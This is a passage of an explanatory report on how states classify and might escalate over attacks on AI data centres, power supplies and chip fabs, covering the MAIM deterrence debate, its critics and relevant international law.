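# Escalation ladders and red lines for attacks on national AI infrastructure

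## What AI infrastructure is and how states rank hostile acts

AI infrastructure is the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence models, the power plants and grid links that supply their electricity, and the factories that make their chips. Governments increasingly see it as a source of military and economic strength. It became a target in war in 2026, when Iran struck commercial data centres in the Gulf in March, and by October Russia and Ukraine had struck each other's.

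A government whose infrastructure is attacked has to decide whether to call the act spying, sabotage, an armed attack or, at the extreme, a threat to the nation's survival. Each label carries different expectations about the response, from expelling a few diplomats to making a nuclear threat. Governments have long practice in making this choice when the target is an embassy or a warship, but little when it is AI infrastructure.

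### The three kinds of target

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. More than ten thousand operate worldwide, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026). Many only store data or host everyday online services. Data centres for AI hold specialised chips, packed so densely that one rack of servers can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a conventional rack. The largest by power is the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts as of November. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

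Nobody can hide a site of that size. The research group Epoch AI studies such sites using satellite images and building permits, and sometimes estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. An intelligence service can presumably do better. Data centres are also difficult to defend because they are large and cannot move. Emily Harding notes in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* (2026) that technology companies have security staff but no air defences of their own. Burying the servers would help, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that an underground site could take three to five times as long to build as a standard one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

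If a data centre burns down, its customers may still have their data, since many keep copies elsewhere. The computing capacity is harder to replace because AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which is scarce. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Location affects how grave an attack would look. Hendrycks and his co-authors want large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city's people. But of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). A missile that lands 60 km from a city does the city no direct harm, but the city and the data centre may well depend on the same grid.

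The power supply is the second target. Most data centres prefer to take their electricity from the grid, through high-voltage lines and substations whose transformers lower the voltage. On-site batteries and generators cover interruptions. The lines and substations stand in the open over such long distances that no one can guard all of them. Large transformers are also slow to replace. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports that, according to industry leaders, buying one takes up to four years, twice as long as in 2021. Analysts at the consultancy PwC gave the same upper figure in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). In April 2026 the US president declared the country's capacity to make grid equipment "dangerously limited" in a *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). The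 waiting times for transformers apply to ordinary orders. After an attack, power could be restored much sooner if the utility had a spare or the government moved its order to the front of the queue.

Some American developers plan to burn gas on site because grid connections take too long. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas generation may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A strike on one of these private plants would cut power to a single campus, whereas a strike on a shared substation may also cut power to homes and hospitals.

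The third target is the chip fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips. One firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). A fab is as visible and immobile as a data centre, and more delicate. *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (Singal, 2026) describes how even a brief power failure or contamination can ruin millions of dollars' worth of wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, and take weeks to recover from. Rebuilding a destroyed fab would take far longer, because a single Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The newest cost about $380 million each, and ASML sold only 44 extreme ultraviolet systems in all of 2024 (Quartz, 2026).

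It can also be unclear which country is the victim of an attack on a fab. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them largely in Taiwan. A strike on a Taiwanese fab could therefore set back AI projects in the United States.

### Why a state would attack them

In a war, the simplest motive for attacking AI infrastructure is to weaken the enemy's forces. The US military has used AI models for intelligence analysis and operational support against Iran and in Venezuela, and these models usually run in a commercial company's secure cloud, as Dennis Murphy of Georgia Tech explained in April 2026. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that serve armed forces to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It adds that a state might attack these data centres to damage a rival's economy or a single industry.

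A state may also attack to punish, even if the target has no military use. It is unclear whether US forces used the data centres that Iran hit in the Gulf. Murphy suggests that Iran may have wanted to punish the United Arab Emirates for its ties with Washington, or may have hit the buildings because it could. Vogt and Kollars also see the strikes as a threat of more to come if Iran did not get what it wanted. One strike can serve several of these purposes, so a victim cannot safely infer the motive from the target.

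The last motive, and the one most specific to AI, is to delay a rival's progress. A government that believes a rival will soon build an AI system powerful enough to give it lasting military dominance may decide to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the major powers already restrain one another through the threat of such sabotage, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A delaying attack would probably come in peacetime, when classification is hardest because states that are not already at war must decide whether the act amounts to an armed attack.

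### The classes a victim can choose from

The table lists five classes of hostile acts, from mildest to gravest, with the usual responses to each. A victim state that places an act in a graver class can still use the milder responses.

| Class | What it covers | Responses it usually opens |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Taking information without damaging anything | Expelling diplomats, criminal charges, sanctions |
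| Sabotage short of force | Deliberate damage or degradation, covert or open, too limited to count as force | Sanctions, public blame, countermeasures |
| Use of force | What Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or employ against each other | Countermeasures, an appeal to the UN Security Council |
| Armed attack | The gravest form of force | Self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, alone or with allies |
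| Threat to national survival | An act that endangers the state's existence or its means of deterring attack | Nuclear threats and, at the extreme, nuclear use |

Countermeasures are steps that would normally break international law, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but that a victim state may take to make the offender stop. They must not involve force. "Use of force" and "armed attack" are legal terms whose thresholds lawyers dispute. The term "threat to national survival" comes from nuclear strategy, and no article of the UN Charter defines it.

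Strategists rank hostile acts on an escalation ladder, an ordered list from mildest to gravest that governments use to plan their own moves and interpret an opponent's. Some of the rungs are separated by thresholds, which are boundaries that both sides recognise. The first use of explosives is a clear threshold because neither side can mistake it or easily deny it. Hendrycks and his co-authors have drawn up a ladder for AI that starts with espionage, passes through covert and then overt sabotage, and reaches kinetic attacks (attacks by physical force, such as with a missile, drone or bomb) and finally wider war. An act's place on this ladder depends heavily on how visible and physical it is, while its legal status depends more on the harm it does. A covert act that does great harm can therefore rank low on the ladder and still raise legal concerns.

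A red line is an act that a state has said or implied will bring a serious response. A government can draw a red line alone, and may draw it badly, whereas a threshold has to be recognised by both sides. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that red lines around AI will depend on how integral the technology is to a country's armed forces. If that is right, the red lines will shift as military use of AI changes. A data centre that handles shopping this year may help plan air strikes the next, and a foreign government may not know.

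However grave an attack, the victim cannot sanction or strike the attacker without knowing who it is. Establishing who carried out an attack is called attribution. Radar may show where a missile came from, but a cyberattack is harder to trace because it often runs through computers in several uninvolved countries. The best evidence may come from spies or intercepts that a government does not want to reveal, so it may know the culprit and still struggle to persuade its allies.

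### Classification as a political choice

The victim is the first to choose among these labels, since no neutral authority assigns them, and it chooses with the consequences in mind. A president who announces that the country has suffered an armed attack has more or less promised to retaliate and looks weak if nothing follows, while calling the same event a technical incident promises nothing. A government that wants to avoid a war therefore has good reason to under-classify, that is, to pick a milder label than the facts would support. Secrecy makes this easier, since the public cannot demand retaliation for an attack it has never heard of. However, a government already looking for grounds to strike gains from a more serious label.

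Proposals for American policy aim to deter attackers while leaving the government free to decide how to respond. Harding wants Washington to say that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical US companies as an attack on the United States, but not to name the companies, so that it isn't committed in advance. She also wants it to respond with decisive force the first time an attacker tests the policy. These aims are in tension, because the vagueness lets a president leave an attack unanswered, while the demand for force the first time removes much of that freedom.

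*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear deterrent posture on AI a significant gap in US strategy. It recommends a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials and a short, deliberately vaguer public statement. Its example responses are sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are much milder than Harding's decisive force. So even people who want the United States to deter attacks on its AI industry disagree about how serious such an attack would be.

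### Four test cases

Four hypothetical attacks, all by one state on another, show where the classes are clear and where they blur.

In the first, the attacker steals model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that contain what it has learned. Whoever copies the file effectively has the model. The theft looks like espionage because the owner still has its copy and nothing is broken. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* places stolen weights above the threshold for covert sabotage on its escalation ladder, on the same rung as attacks that degrade a rival's training. A plausible reason is that the thief gets a finished strategic asset, while ordinary spying yields only knowledge about one.

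In the second case, an attacker secretly interferes with a training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that the finished model is worse than it should have been. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists degraded capabilities as one form of model sabotage, along with degraded efficiency and reliability. The victim may lose months of work and a great deal of money without any physical damage, and it may never find out. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, as Hendrycks and his co-authors note, so a disappointing result looks much like bad luck. The victim therefore has to establish that an attack took place before it can classify the act.

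The next case is a cyberattack that cuts a data centre's power. There is a partial precedent in Russia's disruption of electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, mentioned in an opinion article in CyberScoop. How states classify such an attack depends mainly on its effects. If the generators start and power returns by evening, most governments would probably call it sabotage. If the attack wrecks transformers that take years to replace, or blacks out a hospital and patients die, the same intrusion begins to look like a use of force or an armed attack. The attacker may not have intended those results or been able to control them.

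In the last case, a missile destroys a chip fab. A deliberate strike on another country's territory is a use of force, and few governments would hesitate to call it an armed attack. It is less clear whether the strike also counts as a threat to a state's survival, which would rank higher. A state that depends on the fab for its economy and its weapons might argue that it does. If the fab is in Taiwan, the US government might be tempted to make that argument even though the fab is not its own.

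## Theories of the escalation ladder for AI sabotage

### Kahn's rungs and Schelling's limits

Strategists developed the escalation ladder during the Cold War to work out how a crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union might grow into a nuclear war, and where it might stop. The best-known version, which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in *On Escalation* in 1965, has 44 rungs. They run from an "ostensible crisis", in which governments hint at war without quite meaning it, to "spasm or insensate war", in which they fire everything they have. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. The one Kahn labelled "no nuclear use" comes after rung 20, with 24 rungs above it. He wanted leaders to see that even a nuclear war could stop at many points short of total destruction.

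Kahn did not expect a real crisis to pass through every rung in order, since states can skip rungs or climb back down. They can also escalate by fighting harder, fighting over a wider area, or attacking an ally or client of their main opponent. A government that bombed a data centre in a US partner country to hurt Washington would be escalating in the last of these ways, even if the bombing were small.

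The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why wars stay limited when enemies rarely negotiate about how to fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that they can settle on a limit without talking if each can guess where the other expects to stop. Guessing is easiest when the limit is conspicuous and the acts on either side of it differ in kind rather than in degree. One of his examples was poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could follow the simple rule "no gas", but allowing some gas would have left them to work out how much, where and against whom, with no way to discuss it. The line between conventional and nuclear weapons works the same way, even though the smallest nuclear weapon might do less damage than a large conventional raid.

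Schelling's argument can be used to test any ladder of attacks on AI. Both sides could recognise a limit such as "no explosions at data centres" and see whether the other was keeping to it. "Do not slow our training runs by more than a tenth" would fail the test, because the victim may not know how fast a run would otherwise have gone and the attacker cannot be sure how much harm it will do.

### Five rungs for attacks on AI

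Hendrycks and colleagues drew up a ladder for AI with five rungs, far fewer than Kahn's. The four thresholds between them mark the first covert sabotage, the first overt sabotage, the first kinetic attack and the first hostilities beyond the AI sector. They designed the ladder for a state that fears a rival's coming superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAIM, a state attacks first, before a rival finishes its AI project, instead of retaliating after an attack as it would under MAD.

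**Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, how far it has got and where it is vulnerable. An attacker needs this knowledge to use the higher rungs sensibly. States have spied on each other for so long that they have established ways of responding to espionage.

**Weight theft and covert degradation.** Secret interference with training and the theft of model weights, which the law usually treats as espionage, rank above the covert sabotage threshold. A reader's comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* offers a rationale for ranking theft this high: the gap between a state's AI and its rival's is what threatens it, and theft narrows that gap by advancing the follower, just as sabotage does by setting back the leader.

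The rationale is reasonable as strategy, but it could cause trouble in practice, because a government that steals weights may believe it is only spying while a victim that uses this ladder would see the theft as sabotage. Theft can also make an attack less likely. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first and then copy them. Beijing would then want spies inside the American projects and have little reason to wreck those projects.

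**Open cyberattacks.** Above the overt sabotage threshold, the attacker disrupts a data centre or a nearby power plant in a way the victim is bound to notice, though the victim may still be unsure who did it. An open cyberattack may also do more harm than an attack on the rung above. For example, a cyberattack on a power plant that supplies a city could kill more people than a missile that hits an isolated data centre at night.

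**Kinetic attacks.** The threshold for physical force is the most conspicuous of the four and the closest to what Schelling had in mind. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states will probably not need to cross it, which is partly why they want governments to improve their cyber capabilities. But the rung covers very different acts. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ranks possible attacks by severity in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He puts physical sabotage by unidentified agents well below conventional missile strikes, with the assassination of researchers in between. A fire that might have been an accident is physical but easy to deny, so it does not fit neatly on a ladder that runs from covert acts to overt ones and then to physical ones.

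At the top of the ladder are **wider hostilities**, in which the attacker threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI and the conflict moves onto the older ladders that Kahn and others described. Delaney's list ends with nuclear attacks, either on AI infrastructure or high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent. He considers these far less likely than cyberattacks.

The covert sabotage threshold has a weakness by Schelling's standard, because the attacker crosses it in secret. If the sabotage works as planned, the victim believes nothing has happened.

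### Making the ladder known to both sides

Hendrycks and colleagues want the ladder to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other side knows it, and so on. A threat of sabotage cannot deter a government that has never heard of it. A victim that knows the ladder is also more likely to see a cyberattack on a data centre as a move against one AI project than as the start of a general war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, adds that a state can use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, if every other form of communication has failed.

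Sabotage that stays secret can't serve as a warning, though. A government that wants to warn a rival this way has to let the rival discover the sabotage and guess its purpose, or admit to it in private. Either way, it gives up much of the deniability that made covert action attractive.

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare building data centres in remote places to Cold War practice with missile silos. Remote siting would make the kinetic rung less terrible, but it may also make a strike more tempting. Mueller's chapter describes the opposite policy, in which a state places valuable assets near civilians so that an attack on them looks more likely to escalate. This makes the state's threat to retaliate easier to believe. Where a government should put its data centres therefore depends on whether it worries more about the severity of an attack or its likelihood.

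Another problem is that a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a shopping assistant. Inspections are meant to tell them apart, so that states are less likely to attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to respond until it knows that its rival has crossed a line, but it needs the inspections to know that. He thinks the state could get around this only by threatening other targets, which starts to look like blackmail.

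Hendrycks and Khoja see inspection as growing out of deterrence. States would begin with spying and sabotage, which they can do alone, and turn to agreed verification once they had a strong enough reason. This is possible, but the ladder would then have to work for some years when it was least reliable, because states would have only spies and satellites to detect who had crossed which red line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists much of this as open research, including how countries could explain their ladders to each other and how an attacker could show that it would hit only data centres, not cities.

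### The missing trigger

The most common criticism of MAIM is that nobody can say exactly what would set off an attack. Abecassis approaches this through a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn from earlier work on the subject:

1. The unwanted action cannot happen without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
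4. Others believe that it is able to carry out its threat.
5. Others believe that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side would gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis finds problems with nearly all of them, and considers the first three the most serious. Hendrycks's proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research with no human involvement, each generation designing the next. Abecassis thinks a state that waits for this will have very little time left to act. AI also takes over research gradually, so a developer can approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Strategists call this salami slicing. Moving the line to earlier capabilities does not help much, because a model trained to be better at ordinary programming also becomes better at AI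 research. Developers can then improve it further after training in ways they did not foresee.

Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with a nuclear launch, a single event that radar can detect. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why AI progress is so difficult to monitor. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 when it released R1, a model built with far less infrastructure than American companies used. Progress is also spread across many laboratories and may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. Spying meant to keep both sides informed can itself raise tensions, because it can look like an attempt to steal the lead.

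Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was close to superintelligence and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing project. In a missed warning, American agencies might overlook a new kind of model until it was too late to respond. A government that fears missed warnings enough will tolerate more false alarms. If each side also suspects that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to go first.

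Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough to notice it and intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They argue that no rival has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though the US government has never said exactly when it would retaliate, and that courts enforce laws requiring people to act "reasonably". Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never shot down its aircraft, even though no published rule states exactly when they will.

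These examples show that vagueness can make a rival cautious, but they are less useful to a government deciding whether to attack. NATO commanders can see the aircraft on radar and argue about what to do, whereas a government watching a foreign AI project may not know whether there is anything to respond to. The power grid example is also weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Precise red lines also have drawbacks. According to Mueller's chapter, they show an opponent how far it can safely go, and leaders dislike being bound by them.

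Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence and that critics should not blame MAIM for it. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if no one had written a theory about it. But governments that adopted the theory would prepare for sabotage and watch each other for signs of it. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr made this criticism in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a March 2025 RAND commentary. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes the commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

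Abecassis would move the red line to something outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. This would meet Schelling's test much better, because a chip fab or a gigawatt campus is hard to miss. But the red line would then cover ordinary commercial activity. States would have to treat building AI infrastructure as the provocation, and give up some of the benefits of advanced AI to avoid crossing the line.

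### Whether the threat is credible

The debate often confuses two kinds of deterrence. A state may threaten sabotage to deter its rival from building superintelligence, and the rival may threaten retaliation to deter the sabotage. Critics of MAIM doubt that states would carry out the sabotage, partly because they take the threat of retaliation seriously.

The first objection is that sabotage might not work. The RAND critics argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects covert interference to delay a project rather than end it, since the developer can resume from an earlier saved version of the model. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the two countries regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He admits that this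 is a small sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects much more fragile. In September 2025, they pointed to lax security at most laboratories, chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years, and data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Both sides may be right, because a few attacks could badly hurt a particular project without stopping a country with many companies and sites.

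A threat that only delays a project may not deter it. Suppose a government values success at V, loses C if it is sabotaged, and expects sabotage to stop the project with probability p. If giving up is worth zero, racing has a positive expected value when (1 − p)V > pC, or equivalently when p < V/(V + C). If success is worth nine times the loss from sabotage, the threat deters only if sabotage is more than 90% likely to stop the project. If success means lasting dominance over every rival, V is enormous and the required probability is close to 100%.

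The attacker can make up for unreliable sabotage by raising C, the victim's loss. But damage to a state's AI projects alone can cause only limited losses, so the attacker would have to threaten other things the state values. Abecassis therefore thinks MAIM would drift from deterrence by denial (making a project likely to fail) towards deterrence by punishment (making even success too painful). On the ladder, that means a move towards wider hostilities. He adds that cautious leaders may be easier to deter than the calculation suggests, since they may refuse a gamble with a good average outcome if it could end in disaster.

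The RAND critics also argued that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. If states threaten to sabotage the riskiest methods, a developer has a reason to choose safer ones. A rival that continues anyway has to spend money on protection, which slows it down and reveals its intentions. *Superintelligence Strategy* had made the stronger claim that the threat of sabotage would keep any state from attempting a monopoly.

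Fear of retaliation may also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear war that an attack on American data centres could start. Mueller adds that nuclear and conventional forces probably discourage a large attack on either country's AI sector, because crippling one would take far more than a few bloodless strikes. A sufficiently small or ambiguous attack carries little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody can locate that threshold in advance. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter such an attack either, because a state that is losing the race may be glad to lose its own weaker AI sector if its rival loses a stronger one. The victim would need to threaten something else, and an attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear any threat. Limited, deniable attacks are therefore the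 most likely, and they are also the hardest to classify.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who carries it out. This is true of deterring the project, but attribution still matters to a victim deciding how to respond and to an attacker hoping that its move will be read as a limited warning.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same figures imply a 42% chance of a serious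 sabotage campaign, and about a 17% chance of one in which the United States refuses to back down. These are one person's judgements, but they show that someone can believe the sabotage would happen without believing it would end peacefully.

### Self-defence or aggression

The RAND critics called the threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as far outside acceptable conduct. For MAIM to work, most people would have to come to see large training runs as acts of war.

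Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but argue that the view should change. In their account, a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, and a rival that sabotages the project is defending itself. They write that pursuing such dominance "can be considered an act of war". They concede that few people see it this way yet, but they expect norms to change as security officials come to understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

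Their claim covers only bids for dominance, not AI development in general, which makes it hard to apply. The same training run could produce a medical research tool or a weapons designer, and the company in charge may not have decided which. A government would have to judge a rival's intentions years before any attack, on evidence that even supporters of MAIM call incomplete. The law of anticipatory self-defence, where states accept it at all, requires something much closer to an attack already on its way. Each government would also judge its own case. Washington could call a Chinese project a bid for dominance and its own a precaution, and Beijing could do the reverse.

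The argument also changes where the ladder begins. If a training run can be an act of war, a state that answers one with a cyberattack is responding to its rival's escalation. The rival, which thinks it was only training a model, sees the cyberattack as the first hostile act. The two states could agree on the order of the rungs and still disagree about who escalated first.

### What leaders believe

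Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI would give a state lasting dominance, but a government could go to war over the belief that it would. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects to be in a worse position later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might provoke such an attack. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

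The risk of a preventive attack depends on how large and sudden a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which found the odds highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds also rise if leaders expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a government that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

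Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Most discussion of MAIM is about the reverse case, in which a worried follower sabotages the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the follower's data centres may be in more danger than the leader's. However, their conclusions come from reasoning about scenarios, since no country has ever had such a monopoly.

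The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not let any state escape nuclear deterrence. A government could not test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and the enemy could respond with decoys, moving launchers and isolated control systems. If leaders accepted this, they would expect less from winning the race and fear less from losing it, so V in the calculation above would shrink. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

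Mueller warns that even if Fearon is right, what leaders believe matters more than what is true. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that Beijing does not see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching, and regards the competition as a gradual one in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American analysts do. Both accounts could be accurate if Chinese analysts have worries that their leaders do not yet share, though a single dramatic advance might lead those leaders to share them.

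Clark observes that informing leaders about how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack. Mueller advises the US government not to oversell the military potential of AGI while the US is ahead, but doubts that officials could do much to calm expectations that AI companies encourage to raise money.

### Restraint and resilience

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives meant to make sabotage unattractive rather than organise it. Mazarr calls his "Resilient Equilibrium". He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no country gains control in a single moment. On that assumption, the United States and China have little to gain from attacking each other's AI and could formally promise not to. Each would also watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important part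 is resilience, which means dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, adding spare capacity, and preparing society to cope with disruption. Mazarr argues that peace held in the Cold War because neither side could hope to win by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike routine.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI sector, and they add defences against the new military capabilities that an adversary might gain from AI. They aim to make sure that the United States can survive the transition however it goes and still has choices afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy depends less than Mazarr's plan on progress being gradual, which is an advantage because the pace is so uncertain.

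Resilience is expensive, and most of the money has to be spent before any attack. Mueller points out that protecting some sites may achieve little if an adversary can choose among the ones left exposed, and that private companies may refuse to accept lower efficiency for the sake of national security. Hendrycks and Khoja object because they fear that a race between hidden and heavily protected projects would cause panic, since neither side could see what the other was doing or stop it. Hardening a data centre may reassure its owner but also convince a rival to act before construction is complete.

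Promises of restraint are easy to make but hard to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They identify two difficulties. First, a penalty for breaking a promise that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly more powerful. Second, even if the current government is sincere, its successors may not be, or power may change its own intentions. Patell and Guest doubt that any promise could fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. Real governments are less certain, so a partly believable promise might be enough to keep them from attacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly argue that preventive war is most plausible where states cannot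 credibly commit to restraint.

A promise not to attack AI projects would be easier to check, because any attack would break it immediately, though the victim would have to notice the attack and identify who was responsible. Such a promise would also change how the victim interprets an attack. Under MAIM, a government whose data centre is hit by a cyberattack is supposed to recognise the attack as a warning on a known escalation ladder and reconsider its project. If both countries had promised not to attack each other's AI projects, the same cyberattack would break an agreement, and the victim would have more reason to classify it as more serious and retaliate.

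## What international law calls each kind of attack

No treaty deals specifically with peacetime attacks on AI infrastructure. A government's lawyers would have to classify one using the UN Charter of 1945, two judgments of the International Court of Justice about conflicts in the 1980s, and the statements that governments have since published about cyberattacks. Under all three, the classification depends largely on the harm an act does. A missile strike on a data centre is therefore fairly easy to classify, while a secret cyberattack that breaks nothing is very hard.

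### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions: consent from the state where the force is used, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations".

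Economic pressure, however severe, does not usually count as force. A Dutch government position in the Cyber Policy Portal quotes official advisers who gave suspended trade and frozen assets as examples. Bombing one data centre would be a use of force, but an export ban that kept AI chips from a rival for a year would not, even though the ban might set the rival's projects back further.

The Charter's two articles use different terms, "force" and "armed attack". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, distinguished by their "scale and effects". Nicaragua had sued the United States for mining its harbours, attacking its ports and oil installations, and supporting the contra rebels. The US government said it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours. Under the ruling, if a state sends armed bands across a border, their raid is an armed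 attack if it would have been more than a "mere frontier incident" had regular troops carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or supplies is not an armed attack, though it may be a use of force or an unlawful intervention.

Under the judgment, a state can therefore suffer illegal force without gaining the right to fight back in self-defence. Other states may join in its defence only if it declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. They have no right of "collective" armed response to force short of an armed attack, and the Court did not decide how the victim itself may respond to such force.

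The US government does not accept that the gap exists. It holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence if the response is necessary and proportionate. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of what states have said about cyberattacks and the Charter, found no other state that had publicly taken this view of cyber operations. If an attack on an American data centre fell into the gap, the United States could consider itself free to respond with force while its allies concluded they had no right to join in.

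### Proof, ownership and small attacks that add up

*Oil Platforms* (International Court of Justice, 2003) shows how much a state must prove when it claims self-defence. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked two of its oil platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and injured ten sailors. US forces then attacked two more platform complexes in an operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The Court found that none of the attacks on the platforms qualified as self-defence.

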